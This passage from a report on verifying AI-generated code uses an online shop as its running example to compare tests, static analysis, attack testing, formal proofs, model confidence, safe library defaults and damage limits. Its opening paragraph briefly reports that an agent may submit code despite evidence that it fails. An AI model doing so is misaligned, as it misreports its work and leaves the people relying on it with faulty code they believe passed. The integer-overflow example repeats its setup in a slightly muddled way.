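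An agent's own tests run the code, so they catch crashes and broken features that a reader might miss. They are weakest when the agent has misunderstood the request, because the tests then contain the same misunderstanding. This is why Kimi-K3's 33 checks missed the danger in uploaded files. DeepSeek's work on BackendForge showed that an agent may also submit code despite evidence that it fails.

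A test can also pass without testing anything. Farrag found that one set of tests released with an earlier study defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 sample solutions passed, as did 252 programs with deliberate bugs. Once Farrag ran the checks, none of the buggy programs passed. Running new tests on the old code, as FrontierCode does, exposes this mistake.

The shop's agent tested that a customer can cancel an order. It also needs a test that a stranger can't:

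```
def test_stranger_cannot_cancel():
    order = place_order(customer=alice)
    reply = cancel(order.id, logged_in_as=bob)
    assert reply == "not found"
    assert database.get_order(order.id).status == "open"
    assert payments.refunds == []
```

The last two lines matter because faulty code could issue the refund first and refuse the request afterwards. An agent can write this test in seconds, but somebody has to think of the rule. The owner can state it in plain English without reading any code.

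Unusual inputs, such as very large or negative numbers and text with accented letters, are easier to generate automatically. People seldom put them in their examples. Farrag tested programs with inputs generated by GPT-6 Luna and found faults in 36 that had passed the benchmark's tests.

### Static analysis

Static analysis can cover every file, but it misses flaws that no pattern describes, as the comparisons of static graders with manual inspection showed. CodeQL had applicable queries for 21 of the 31 flaws in Chen and colleagues' comparison but identified none of them. It also found none of the 90 vulnerabilities in *Broken by Default*. Both samples consist of flaws that other methods had found, so they probably understate how much CodeQL catches in ordinary code.

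False alarms are the other difficulty. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that traditional tools often produced far more warnings on real projects than LLM-based detectors did, and that most of the traditional tools' warnings were false. The LLM-based detectors also had high false-alarm rates.

Using a model to filter warnings from a traditional static analysis tool may work better. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese technology company Tencent in which the best filters removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms. A team would also need to know how many warnings about real faults a filter keeps, since discarding every warning would also eliminate the false alarms. A filter also cannot recover flaws that the static analysis tool never reported.

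### Attack testing and formal proof

Attacking the running application is a good way to confirm a reviewer's suspicion, because a successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw. Chen and colleagues used working attacks to confirm 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence that there is no flaw. On the BaxBench services, the experts' attacks and GPT-5's each missed flaws that the other exposed. The tester also needs to know what counts as a successful attack, for example whether packers are allowed to see customers' phone numbers.

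A formal proof covers every possible input within its assumptions, including inputs nobody would think of testing. Suppose the shop stores an order's total in cents as a 32-bit whole number, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A mug costs 1,500 cents. A program called a solver can search for a whole number *q* such that

1,500 × *q* > 2,147,483,647

Suppose a shop's code calculates the total for an order of $15 mugs in cents and stores it as a 32-bit signed integer. A solver can search for quantities that make the total too large to store, and the smallest it finds is 1,431,656. In many programming languages, an order for that many mugs would make the total wrap around to about minus $21 million. An ordinary test is unlikely to try such a large order. If the code first rejects orders for more than 1,000 mugs, the solver can prove that no accepted order causes this overflow.

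*Broken by Default* used a solver called Z3 to prove that the 90 vulnerabilities it reports were real. Older work cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues ran formal checks on 331,000 C programs from nine models and found at least 62% vulnerable. Those models are out of date, and C leaves more memory handling to the programmer than most languages used for online shops.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, which states what the program must do. If the specification doesn't cover who may cancel an order, code that lets strangers cancel it can still meet the specification. The proof may also assume that the database and the payment company behave as documented. For a small shop, it makes most sense to prove a few critical rules, such as that refunds never exceed the original payment.

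### Whether the model knows its code is insecure

Owners could do much less checking if a model's confidence showed which code was secure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs it rates as 80% likely to be secure are secure. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, found that three models were far too confident. On 100 short Python tasks, only about 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs both worked and were secure, while its average stated confidence was roughly 60%.

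The results were worse in real projects. On 125 tasks, 70% to 83% of the models' patches failed the standard for secure code even though the models had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure. Much of the increase in calibration error came from patches that failed to build, which counted as insecure. On the short tasks, leaving out code that failed its functional tests lowered the calibration error by 31% to 39%, so it makes sense to run those tests before asking a model whether the code is secure.

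All three models are small or old, and newer ones may estimate more accurately whether their code is correct. For now, low confidence can help a reviewer decide which code to read first, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip a check.

### Safe defaults

A library can prevent some faults by making the insecure version harder to write. Signed tokens are the clearest example. After a customer logs in, the shop's server gives the browser a token containing the customer's number and a signature made with a secret key. If anyone changes the number, the signature no longer matches. The token also names the algorithm used to sign it. The server should accept only the algorithm it chose, because otherwise the sender can influence how the server checks the token.

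Among the working programs for this task in Santos de Moura and colleagues' experiment, 73% were insecure in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The same 32 models wrote all of them. The insecure programs that the researchers inspected did check the signature with the key, but accepted any algorithm from the same family. The Python library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer lists the permitted algorithms, so nearly every Python program did:

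```
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

This flaw is milder than many because a forger would normally still need the key. The benchmark also has few tasks of this type. But the gap is very large, and the safe YAML loader in JavaScript had a similar effect.

The shop's own code can work the same way. Suppose the only function for loading an order is `get_order(order_id, customer)`, and it returns nothing if the customer doesn't own the order. An agent that uses this function when adding gift cards a year later gets the ownership check automatically. The agent could still bypass the function with its own query, but a reviewer or a simple static rule can check for that.

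### Limiting the damage

Some faults will get past every check, so teams also need ways to limit the damage. There is little experimental evidence on how well these measures work with coding agents, but the reasons for using them are straightforward.

The agent should work on a test database with invented customers and should not have the password to the live one, so it can't delete real orders even if it misreads an instruction. The test database should be about as large as the real one, or slow queries will go unnoticed. Test versions of the payment and email services prevent trial runs from charging or emailing anyone.

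Narrow permissions limit what faulty code can do after release. An attacker who finds an SQL injection flaw in an order page can't use it to delete tables if the page's database account can only read orders and change their status. A daily limit on refunds, enforced outside the new code, caps how much money a bug in that code can wrongly refund each day.

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. If the shop has 1,000 orders a day and sends 5% of them through the new checkout, that is 50 a day. A fault that breaks one checkout in 20 has a 92% chance of appearing on the first day (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A double charge that affects one order in 10,000 would take about 200 days to appear on average. A missing permission check may never be noticed, because a stranger's request succeeds without an error.

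Rollback means returning to the previous version. It works only if the old code can still read the data, so a migration should leave the old `phone` column in place for a while. Rollback does not restore deleted data, so the shop also needs backups that the agent cannot access.

The table matches each measure to the faults it is most likely to catch or prevent. An asterisk marks faults that the measure can catch or prevent only if someone states the rule first.

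| Measure | Faults |
|---|---|
| Human review | Wrong business rules*, missing permission checks*, poor design |
| Second model | Coding mistakes, memory errors, a missing check that similar code has |
| Functional tests | Broken features, damage to older features, double refunds* |
| Static analysis | Known dangerous patterns, such as SQL injection |
| Attack testing | Injection, unsafe file handling, access to other people's data* |
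| Formal proof | Number overflows, memory errors, refunds above the original payment* |
| Safe defaults | Unsafe parsers, weak token checks, orders loaded without an owner check* |
| Staged release | Crashes, slow pages and other frequent, visible errors |
| Separate data, narrow permissions, rollback | None, but they reduce the damage |
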